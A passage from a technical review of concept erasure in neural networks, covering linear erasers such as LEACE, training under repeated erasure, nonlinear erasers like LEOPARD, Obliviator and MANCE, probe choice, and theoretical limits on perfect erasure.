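The slope $\gamma_r$ is negative for a counterweight, and $\text{own}_r$ is the part that does not depend on the neurons' signal. Of 81 later units, 68 followed this law, and 52 of those were counterweights. Suppose the important neurons add 4 points to the correct answer's lead and a counterweight subtracts 1. Removing the neurons' signal also removes the counterweight's subtraction, so the lead falls by 3 points instead of 4. This looks like compensation, although the counterweight has not computed whether the statement is true. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the effect they checked to normalisation, far less than the earlier estimate, but they studied a different task and different components.

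Layers often counteract each other even in unedited networks. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction accordingly.

A linear eraser could remove the same kind of opposition, because it erases the signal that the counterweights respond to. Amnesic probing would then underestimate how much the network relies on the concept, even if no later layer recovers it. New linear probes could help distinguish the two cases. Their accuracy should rise after the edited layer if the output survives because later layers have made the concept linearly readable again, but stay near the baseline if it survives only because the opposition has disappeared.

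## Networks trained while linear erasure is applied

A network that keeps training with a linear eraser inside it can learn to use a nonlinear form of the concept, which the eraser doesn't remove. This happened in a small synthetic network when the eraser was refitted every few steps and followed by a nonlinear block. A test on a real image network is consistent with this, but it doesn't show how much of the nonlinear information came from training.

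### The question that LEACE left open

The erasers in the previous section acted on trained networks. *LEACE* suggested applying concept scrubbing during pretraining or fine-tuning, so that a network would learn its task without linear access to the concept. The paper left open whether gradient descent would "circumvent" this constraint by encoding the concept in a completely nonlinear way.

Recovery is more likely when the network is trained with the eraser in place. In a fixed network, later layers can recover the concept only if their existing weights already decode it. During training, if the concept helps with the task, gradient descent favours changes that make it usable again. The layers below the eraser can change how they encode the concept, and the layers above can learn to decode it.

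### A bird classifier with LEACE at block 9

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* tested this on DINOv2, with all the network's weights trainable. The task was to tell land birds from water birds. The researchers combined photographs of birds with photographs of places, so that in all 2,066 training images, land birds appeared on land and water birds on water. The background therefore predicted the class perfectly, and the network could fit the labels without using the bird.

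The test set contained 256 new birds on both kinds of background. The researchers measured *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird type and background. Ordinary training reached only 51.6%.

When the network was trained with LEACE erasing the background at block 9, a nonlinear probe could still detect the background there with an AUROC above 0.98. A newly trained linear probe scored 0.59, and the direction that had separated the backgrounds before training scored 0.44 (chance is 0.5). Within the next two layers, linear probes could detect the background again.

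After LEACE, the two backgrounds had equal means at block 9, but their covariance matrices still had different orientations. A nonlinear probe restricted to the two directions of greatest variance reached 0.842, so much of the difference lay in those two dimensions.

The probes show that the background was available to later layers, but not that the classifier relied on it. Worst-group accuracy is better evidence of reliance. At block 9, training penalties that discourage the classifier from responding to the background direction reached 85.9% to 93.8% worst-group accuracy and outperformed LEACE. This is consistent with the classifier still using the background after LEACE, but LEACE may also have removed information about the birds.

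The recovery within two layers has more than one possible cause. The paper attributes it to later layers computing products of their inputs, which turns the covariance difference back into a difference between means. However, the researchers describe their representation as DINOv2's summary vector, and the network also keeps a vector for each image patch. If the eraser edited only the summary vector, attention could have copied information about the background back from the patch vectors.

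### Whether training created the nonlinear information

The paper describes information about the background as moving from the means into the covariances. But LEACE leaves covariance differences in place, so a nonlinear probe might have succeeded at block 9 without any further training. A nonlinear probe fitted to the original network also stayed above 0.98, which suggests that much of the nonlinear information was already present before that training.

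The bird experiment shows that nonlinear information remained after training under LEACE, but not that gradient descent put it there. A direct test of whether it did would apply LEACE to block 9 before and after training and compare how much nonlinear information is left. The experiment also covers only one network and one dataset, with results averaged over three training runs.

The same paper's synthetic experiments are more informative about what training adds, because the researchers measured the nonlinear part throughout training.

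### Training with a fixed eraser

The paper's theory starts with a linear network. Its input $x$ consists of several core features and one unwanted feature $x_u$, which plays the part of the concept. An encoder computes $Wx$, a fixed projection $P$ removes the direction that originally carried $x_u$, and a linear output step with weights $w$ makes the prediction:

$$\hat{y} = w^\top P W x$$

Let $W_u$ be the column of $W$ that encodes $x_u$, and let $\delta$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction. For squared loss, $\delta$ is the prediction error. During training, $W_u$ changes at the rate

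$$\dot{W}_u = -(Pw)\,\mathbb{E}[\delta\, x_u]$$

The output step already reads the core features along the vector $Pw$. The expectation measures how strongly the network's errors correlate with the concept. If the concept helps with the task, erasing it creates such a correlation, and training pushes the encoder to represent the concept along $Pw$, where the fixed projection doesn't remove it. If the errors are uncorrelated with the concept, training doesn't push the encoder to do this.

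If the loss is squared error and the concept is independent of the core features, the network's weight on the concept initially grows at the rate $\beta_u\lVert Pw\rVert^2$, where $\beta_u$ is the weight the best linear predictor would give the concept. For example, if $\beta_u = 2$, $\lVert Pw\rVert^2 = 1$ and the step size is 0.05, one gradient step raises the weight from 0 to 0.1.

This new encoding is linear, so a new linear probe can find it and a new eraser can remove it. But because the encoding lies along the direction of the core features, the new eraser also removes part of them.

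Stopping early can preserve some of the erasure's effect if a core feature is closely correlated with the concept. The network can then use that feature to remove most of the extra loss caused by the erasure before it has fully restored the concept. In a simplified version of the model with a correlation of 0.95, when the weight on the core feature peaks, about 2% of the extra loss remains and the weight on the concept is back to 53% of its original value. Without a correlated feature, the weight on the concept would be back to over 85% by the time the loss had fallen that far. If training continues, this weight returns to its original value in both cases.

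### Refitting the eraser during training

When a concept becomes linearly readable again, the natural response is to refit the eraser. *Shaping & Monitoring* tested refitting in the same small network that contained hidden products before any training. The network had seven independent inputs, six core features and the unwanted feature, with one ReLU block below the eraser and one above it. The researchers trained it for 10,000 steps without an eraser and another 6,000 with one. Their eraser projected out the direction that correlated with the concept, which meets the zero-covariance condition for linear guardedness.

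The best possible accuracy on the task was 79.2% with the concept and 60.8% without it. The researchers fitted a new eraser and measured accuracy immediately afterwards to check whether the network still depended on a linear encoding. The table shows the results from late in training, over five runs.

| Setup | Accuracy after a fresh erasure | Size of the nonlinear code relative to the whole vector |
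|---|---|---|
| Eraser never refitted | 57–60% | 5–6% |
| Eraser refitted every 20 steps | 78.8–79.0% | 27–29% |
| Refitted every 20 steps, no block above the eraser | 50–51% | 11–13% |

When the eraser was held fixed during training, the network rebuilt a linear encoding of the concept within 100 steps. A linear probe then explained all of the concept's variance ($R^2$ = 1.00). A fresh erasure still worked, but at first it lowered accuracy to below 60.8% because it also removed part of the core features.

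When the eraser was refitted during training, the network also rebuilt a linear encoding between refits at first. But after 600 to 800 steps, a newly fitted eraser hardly affected its accuracy. A linear probe's $R^2$ just before each refit fell to between 0.12 and 0.27, while an MLP probe still reached 0.95 to 0.96. The network used the concept about as well as it could have without an eraser, but encoded it in a form that linear erasure could not remove.

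### How the concept moves into the covariances

The new code was close to a product of the concept and the core features. If the vector contains both a core feature $c$ and the product $c\,x_u$, the correlation between them has the same sign as $x_u$. The covariances then encode the concept, as in the earlier example of two diagonal clouds.

The researchers modeled the trained network's code as the concept times a linear function of the core features, divided by the length of the input. The fitted formula explained 92% to 94% of the code's variance.

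The code already made up 8% to 9% of the vector when refitting began. Training with refitting roughly tripled that share and enabled the block above to read the code.

Refitting has this effect because the network can bring the concept back in two ways, which develop at different speeds. The linear one is fast because the output step can already read whatever the encoder writes along $Pw$. The nonlinear one is slower because it needs both a useful code and a block that can decode it, and improving either barely lowers the loss while the other is weak.

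If the eraser is fixed, the network soon recovers its accuracy by using a linear encoding of the concept. Its errors then no longer correlate with the concept, so there is little training pressure to develop a nonlinear encoding. Refitting the eraser repeatedly removes the linear encoding, so the pressure continues. Refitting does not remove the product that encodes the concept nonlinearly, so the nonlinear encoding can keep growing from one refit to the next.

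It is unclear how often the eraser must be refitted to produce the nonlinear code. In a separate test on a similar network, with one run per setting, the nonlinear code appeared when the eraser was refitted at least once every 10 steps. When it was refitted every 20 steps or less often, the linear encoding returned, with a linear probe's $R^2$ between 0.90 and 0.93. The five-run experiment produced the nonlinear code with refitting every 20 steps, so 20 steps is not a general threshold.

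The researchers know of no earlier work on training under repeated linear erasure. Their analysis doesn't rule out that the concept could remain encoded in other forms, such as its products with several core features, which matching the covariances would not necessarily remove.

### Why the layers above the eraser matter

The last row of the table comes from a control in which only a linear output step followed the eraser. This network could not use the code, because the product is uncorrelated with the concept. Let $h_{\text{code}}$ be the nonlinear code in the erased vector. With squared loss, just after an exact erasure and with the core features fitted perfectly,

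$$\mathbb{E}[\delta\, w^\top h_{\text{code}}] = -\beta_u\, w^\top \mathbb{E}[x_u\, h_{\text{code}}] = 0$$

Giving the code more weight in the output step therefore doesn't reduce the loss. The network kept rebuilding the concept linearly instead, and each refit removed some core features along with it. After about 600 steps, its accuracy was no better than chance, well below the 60.8% it could have reached by ignoring the concept.

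When the researchers put LEACE at the bird classifier's last layer, the nonlinear probe failed along with the linear ones, unlike at block 9. Several of DINOv2's nonlinear layers follow the eraser at block 9 and can learn to decode what it leaves, but only the classifier's output stage follows it at the last layer.

An appendix of *Shaping & Monitoring* attributes the last-layer result to the output stage being linear and therefore unable to use a nonlinear code. But according to the description of the experiment, the trainable network's output stage has three layers and nonlinear units, which could in principle decode a product. Even a linear output stage wouldn't explain why the probe failed, because in the one-run version of the synthetic control, an MLP probe read the concept with an $R^2$ of 0.93 although the network could not use it. The final layer of DINOv2 may instead hold the background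 mostly in linear form, which LEACE removes.

The network still computed the background. In last-layer runs that refitted LEACE at every training step, the researchers also probed the vectors just before erasure. Linear probes for the background scored above 0.96 throughout, for both DINOv2 and ResNet-50, an older image network. Removing the eraser after training would therefore make the background available again.

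Those probes don't establish whether training had built up a nonlinear code at the last layer. The nonlinear probe beat the linear one by at most 0.004, which the paper takes as a sign that no such code had formed. But the linear probe already scored above 0.96, so a nonlinear code could have raised the score only slightly. The nonlinear probe's failure after the erasure is stronger evidence against such a code.

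Erasing the background also became more likely to damage information about the birds, because the direction that separated the backgrounds turned towards the one that separated the birds during training. In DINOv2, the cosine between them rose from 0.04 to 0.39, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction.

### Training on linearly erased images

Another way to test what networks can learn without linear information is to erase it from the inputs before training. Quirke and Belrose did this in image experiments, using LEACE and quadratic erasers to erase each image's class from its pixels. No layer comes before the eraser, so the network can't re-encode anything before erasure. The entire network acts as the decoder and has to predict the erased class.

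LEACE made the class harder to learn for every network and dataset, and raised the final loss. On standardised CIFAR-10 images, the area under the loss curve grew by 19% for the MLP and by 2% for ConvNeXt V2. The 2% increase is within the variation between runs.

The slowdown changed little with network width or depth, and widening a network beyond roughly 500 to 1,000 units did not make the erased images easier to learn, so a lack of capacity doesn't seem to be the cause. The slowdown fits earlier evidence, cited in the paper, that networks learn from simple statistics such as class means before they learn from more complex ones. Without a difference in means, they have to start with the more complex statistics.

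These experiments used small images. The paper reports losses instead of accuracies, so readers can't tell how many images the networks eventually classified correctly. Still, LEACE removes at most nine of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, since there are ten classes, and ConvNeXt V2 learned the classes from the remaining dimensions almost as easily as from the original images.

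## Whether erasers built against nonlinear probes prevent recovery

Nonlinear erasers can reduce a nonlinear probe's accuracy to near the majority baseline, but none guarantees that a different probe will also fail. Linear erasure fails against nonlinear probes because it protects only against linear ones, and an eraser built against one family of nonlinear probes can likewise fail against another. Newer erasers are designed to make the vectors fully independent of the concept, but in practice they can only reduce the dependence they detect in a finite sample.

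### Why protection against one kernel does not transfer

A *kernel* measures the similarity of two vectors by comparing a list of their nonlinear features. For a quadratic kernel, the features are the coordinates, their squares and their pairwise products. Kernelised erasure applies a linear eraser to these features instead of to the vector itself. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues adapted RLACE in this way in 2022. They found that it could prevent an adversary that used the same kernel from recovering the erased concept, but the protection did not transfer to other nonlinear adversaries.

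One reason is that different kernels use different features. In the earlier cube example, the concept is the sign of $x_1x_2x_3$, and every quadratic feature has the same mean in both classes. A quadratic eraser therefore removes nothing, and a probe with a cubic kernel can still recover the concept perfectly.

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* points out that a linear eraser in feature space stops only probes that are linear in that space, so a nonlinear probe on the same features can still recover the concept. For the two classes with mean 0 and variances 1 and 9, the quadratic features are $x$ and $x^2$. Only $x^2$ has different class means, so the eraser deletes it and keeps $x$. A probe that squares $x$ recovers the deleted feature and classifies 74% of inputs correctly, as before.

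### Matching whole distributions

A stronger approach compares the classes' full distributions after erasure. With a Gaussian kernel $k(x,x') = e^{-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/\tau^2}$, the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) between two classes is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

where $x$ and $x'$ come from one class and $y$ and $y'$ from the other. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical, in which case every possible probe fails.

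LEOPARD, the eraser from *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, searches for the orthogonal projection that minimizes this quantity. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep, and the concept became steadily harder to recover as that number fell. The table gives results for gender in BERT's vectors of the biographies. In the "cascaded" version, LEACE first removes the difference in means.

| Version | Dimensions kept | Gender accuracy (baseline 53.5%) | Occupation accuracy |
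|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 768 | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| Cascaded | 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Cascaded | 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Standard | 10 | 58.8% | 53.4% |

LEOPARD thus hid gender from this probe only by deleting most of the representation, which lowered occupation accuracy by 14 to 27 points. A projection can remove directions but can't reshape what remains, so if the classes differ slightly in hundreds of directions, it must remove hundreds. On tweets, a probe could still predict dialect with about 57% accuracy when only 15 of 300 dimensions were kept, against a baseline of 50%.

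The ranking of erasers also depends on how recovery is measured. Gender was easier to recover after FaRM, an older nonlinear eraser, than after the 50-dimensional LEOPARD projection when measured by accuracy (58.8% against 54.1%), but harder when measured by description length (237,000 bits against 194,000).

### Obliviator and a probe that failed too early

Obliviator trains a small network to transform the vectors, so it can reshape them as well as delete directions. Training lowers the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) between the transformed vectors and the concept, while preserving their dependence on the original vectors and, if available, the task labels. For a binary concept, HSIC is MMD² times a constant. Obliviator repeats this training in several rounds and refines the features between rounds.

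The researchers also tested a single round with a deeper network and no refinement. Their MLP probes then did no better than chance, but a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel predicted the concept with about 80% accuracy. Anyone who tested only MLPs at that point would have reported a successful erasure. After the refinement step reduced the number of dimensions in the same vectors, the MLPs did about as well as the kernel machine. The refinement can't have added information, so the MLPs had failed earlier because the task was hard to learn.

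For their main results, the researchers kept erasing until the highest accuracy from three MLP runs and seven kernel machine settings was close to the majority baseline. A larger MLP and random forests recovered less than these probes. The larger MLP's accuracy on its own training examples also fell to near chance. This is better evidence of erasure than a low held-out score, because a flexible probe can normally memorise its training data.

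Even so, a score close to an unbalanced baseline can hide a noticeable difference between groups. If the erased vectors were independent of gender, an occupation classifier trained on them would give each label equally often to women and men. For biographies after Obliviator, the two rates still differed by 0.0147 on average over 28 occupations, or 0.41 in total. If women and men were equally common, someone who saw only the predicted occupation could guess gender with an accuracy of

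$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4}(0.41) \approx 60\%$$

In the actual data, where 53.7% of the biographies describe men, the same difference could produce an accuracy of only about 57%. LEOPARD's 50-dimensional projection has the same problem, since the probe was within a point of the baseline even though the label rates differed by 0.29 in total, which corresponds to 57% accuracy in a balanced population.

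### MANCE and its choice of probe

MANCE trains an MLP to predict the concept and then moves each vector in the direction that most changes the MLP's prediction. To limit damage, it moves vectors only in directions along which nearby unedited vectors vary. It trains a new MLP every eight rounds, because each edit can expose information that the previous MLP did not use. The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and CovMatch.

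*MANCE* compares the erasers on the 13 language models and three concepts described earlier, again limiting how much accuracy a second task may lose. MANCE++ stayed within a 1-point limit in 33 of the 39 cases and ended 1.7 points from the baseline on average. With a 3-point limit, it stayed within the limit in 37 cases and ended 0.1 points from the baseline on average. Gender was the hardest concept to remove without losing much accuracy on the second task. MANCE++ got within half a point of the baseline for 3 of the 13 models with a 1-point limit, and for 12 with a 5-point limit.

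These are large improvements over LEACE, which left the probe about 19 points above the baseline on average. But the probe that measured the leakage was also an MLP, so the test mostly shows that MANCE++ works against the type of probe it trained against. This probe had already missed gender information in one model after LEACE. The researchers again chose the best round by its test score, and they describe the results as measurements under a fixed probe protocol, not as guarantees.

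The comparison with Obliviator is uncertain because its results differ between two of the paper's tables. In one table, Obliviator stays within the 1-point limit in 13 of the 39 cases, with no leakage in those cases. In the other, it stays within the limit in all 39, with an average leakage of 4.3 points.

### Testing with other kinds of probe

Simai and colleagues train an *autoencoder*, in which an encoder network compresses the vector into a code and a decoder network reconstructs the vector from it. The decoder also receives the concept label, so the code doesn't need to contain the concept. Training also penalizes dependence between the code and the concept, as measured by HSIC. They use the code as the erased vector.

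This approach loses much less task information than Obliviator. On BERT's biography vectors, with gender accuracy reduced to about 56%, it kept occupation accuracy at about 74%, compared with about 61% for Obliviator with task labels and 56% without them. Erasure was less complete for Llama, where gender accuracy stayed around 63% and occupation accuracy was about 81%.

The researchers chose a five-layer MLP as their main probe because it was the strongest in their search, then tried to recover the concept from the codes with three other kinds of probe. The table shows how accurately each probe predicted the concept.

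| Probe | Gender, biographies | Dialect, DIAL-MENTION | Dialect, DIAL-SENTIMENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 53.7% | 50.1% | 63.1% |
| Four-layer MLP | 55.6% | 52.9% | 64.1% |
| Kernel support vector machine | 54.3% | 56.0% | 63.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8% | 57.3% | 62.4% |

No single probe was strongest on all three datasets. On DIAL-MENTION, where the task is to tell whether a tweet mentions another user, the MLP missed more than half of the leak. Simai and colleagues conclude that their findings don't depend on the MLP. This is fair for the broad result, since even 57.3% accuracy is far below what a probe can reach on unerased vectors.

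They also tested for dependence without a probe, using a *permutation test*. This test shuffles the concept labels many times and checks whether the HSIC is unusually high with the true labels compared with the shuffled ones. They ran it on 20 separate samples of held-out tweets at each of three sizes. The false-alarm rate was 5%, so if there were no dependence, about one of the 20 tests at each size would still reject by chance.

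| Examples per sample | Dependence detected, DIAL-MENTION | Dependence detected, DIAL-SENTIMENT |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 2,000 | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| 5,000 | 13 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

The codes therefore still depend on dialect, but so weakly that a test needs thousands of examples to detect the dependence. With only 1,000 examples, the test would have found no evidence of it. Erasure lowered HSIC by a factor of at least 84 on the first dataset and 67 on the second.

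Someone trying to recover the concept may also know how the eraser works. In a related test, the researchers edited a language model's vectors to change toxic content to non-toxic, then trained new probes to recover the original toxicity. After an edit that matches means and covariances, a probe reached 71.3% accuracy. This edit is invertible, and undoing it first raised accuracy to 84.9%, close to the 86.8% reached on unedited vectors. The autoencoder's map has no inverse, so this attack did not help, but a probe could still recover toxicity with 77.1% accuracy.

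### What the autoencoder's guarantee assumes

Simai and colleagues prove that their method achieves "perfect nonlinear guardedness" under certain conditions. In the notation used so far, $Z$ is the concept, $X$ the original vector and $\tilde{X}$ the erased one. The theorem assumes that:

1. each vector is determined by the concept and some other content $U$, so that $X = f(U, Z)$, and no two combinations give the same vector;
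2. $U$ is independent of $Z$;
3. the decoder reconstructs $X$ exactly from $\tilde{X}$ and $Z$;
4. $\tilde{X}$ is independent of $Z$ in the whole population, not just in a sample.

The theorem's fourth assumption is already that no probe can recover the concept. The theorem adds only that the erased vector keeps as much other information as possible. It doesn't address whether training achieves independence, so it isn't evidence that the concept is gone.

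The trained models don't meet these conditions exactly. The permutation tests contradict the fourth condition for both sets of tweets. Reconstruction is good but imperfect, and small errors can matter. When the researchers replaced a language model's final vectors with reconstructions at every step of text generation, the text became unusable even when the concept was left unchanged. The second condition is unrealistic for biographies because occupation, which erasure should preserve, is correlated with gender.

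To test what happens when the second assumption fails, the researchers built synthetic data with a four-valued concept and three other features, and made one of those features increasingly dependent on the concept. An MLP probe for the concept stayed near chance (25%) throughout. The two independent features remained almost perfectly readable, while the dependent one gradually became harder to recover. At least in this 16-dimensional data and with this one kind of probe, dependence between the concept and the content reduced what the code preserved but caused no detectable leak of the concept.

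Simai and colleagues state that their guarantees apply to representations that meet the conditions, and that training may not produce such representations. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* likewise calls a theoretical guarantee for optimal nonlinear erasure an open problem.

### Limits on perfect erasure

Some loss is unavoidable even for an ideal eraser. If $\tilde{X}$ is a function of $X$ and is independent of the concept, then Simai and colleagues show that

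$$I(X; \tilde{X}) = H(X \mid Z) - H(X \mid \tilde{X}, Z) \le H(X \mid Z)$$

The erased vector can therefore keep at most the information that remains uncertain about the original once the concept is known.

This upper limit isn't always achievable. Suppose $X$ has two equally likely values in class 0 and three other equally likely values in class 1. If the erased vector is independent of the class, it must take each value with the same probability in both classes. A deterministic eraser maps some set of original values to each erased value, and that set has probability 0, 1/2 or 1 in class 0 and 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 in class 1. These probabilities match only at 0 and 1, so the eraser must map everything to a single value, which destroys all the information. An eraser that adds randomness could keep some of it. Continuous vectors avoid this particular obstacle, but the map that gives both classes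 the same distribution may be too irregular to learn.

The cost for a task depends on how strongly its labels correlate with the concept. Suppose a share $p_1$ of women and $p_0$ of men are nurses, and women and men are equally common. A classifier that uses perfectly erased vectors must label the same share $q$ of each group as nurses. It misclassifies at least $|p_1 - q|$ of the women and $|p_0 - q|$ of the men, so

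$$\text{accuracy} \le 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_1 - p_0|$$

In the example where 90% of nurses are women and 90% of surgeons are men, perfectly erasing gender limits a classifier's accuracy to 60%, however good the original vectors were.

An experiment with Obliviator tested how correlation between dialect and sentiment affects erasure. The researchers varied the share of "happy" tweets written in African-American English, with the opposite proportions for "sad" tweets, and measured sentiment accuracy as they erased dialect.

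| Share of African-American English among happy tweets | Sentiment accuracy before erasure | With dialect accuracy at 65% | With dialect accuracy at 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 72.9% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 68.8% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 64.1% | 57.8% |

Erasure barely reduced sentiment accuracy when dialect and sentiment were uncorrelated, but reduced it by nearly 15 points with an 80% split. The paper attributes the growing loss to skewed samples, which give a biased estimate of how strongly dialect and the vectors depend on each other. But some loss would remain even with a perfect estimate. If both sentiments are equally common, the highest sentiment accuracy possible after complete erasure is 100% for uncorrelated data and 70% for data with an 80% split.

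For the biographies, the bound doesn't explain most of the measured loss of occupation accuracy. Before erasure, the rates at which a classifier assigned each occupation to women and to men differed by 0.57 in total. If the true occupations differ by about as much, perfect erasure limits occupation accuracy to roughly 87%, which is above the 80% that BERT's original vectors allow. The drops to between 54% and 74% therefore seem to come mainly from how BERT mixes gender with occupation, and from the erasers themselves. Results for DeepSeek, a larger language model, support this explanation. When Obliviator used the occupation labels, it brought gender probes to chance with only a mild loss of occupation accuracy.

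### The conjecture that general nonlinear erasure is intractable

In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can erase concepts from arbitrary data so that no nonlinear function can recover them, unless the method uses some information about how the data were generated. They argue from the case of an encrypted concept, which looks like random noise without the key, and the eraser doesn't have the key.

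For example, this would defeat an autoencoder when each vector consists of a random string $s$ and one more bit $b$. A secret function turns $s$ into 0 or 1, and $b$ is the concept if the result is 0 and its opposite if the result is 1. The first two assumptions of the autoencoder theorem hold, with $s$ as the other content. Deleting $b$ would erase the concept perfectly, because $s$ alone is independent of it. But training would favour keeping $b$, because the decoder needs it to reconstruct the vector without the secret function. Keeping $b$ would also not raise the independence penalty above sampling noise, since no feasible test can detect that $s$ and $b$ together reveal the concept. The training objective would therefore appear perfectly satisfied while the code still contained the whole concept.

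The case with 50 random signs, where the concept is whether the number of negative ones is even, doesn't even need a secret. The two classes have different distributions, so the MMD is not zero. But if the kernel's width $\tau$ equals the typical distance between two vectors,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = 4\left(\frac{1 - e^{-0.04}}{2}\right)^{50} \approx 2 \times 10^{-85}$$

The sampling error of an estimate from $n$ examples shrinks roughly as $1/n$, so no dataset could reveal this difference. That MMD and HSIC are zero only under independence therefore gives no protection against such codes.

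The good results of nonlinear erasers don't refute the conjecture, since it concerns arbitrary data and the experiments cover gender, dialect and a few other concepts in existing networks. The conjecture also doesn't rule out erasing these concepts. A network's later layers have to use its representations, so gradient descent is unlikely to find a code that gradient descent can't learn to decode. This kind of regularity in the data may make practical erasure possible, but nobody has stated it precisely enough to prove that a trained eraser succeeds.

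Information can also survive a limited eraser without being encrypted. Adversarial scrubbing (AdS) trains a language model against a network that tries to predict the concept. The Obliviator researchers compared AdS with other earlier erasers on BERT models fine-tuned for each task, using MLPs and kernel machines as probes. On all three datasets, even the best of these erasers left the concept predictable at 12 to 14 points above chance.
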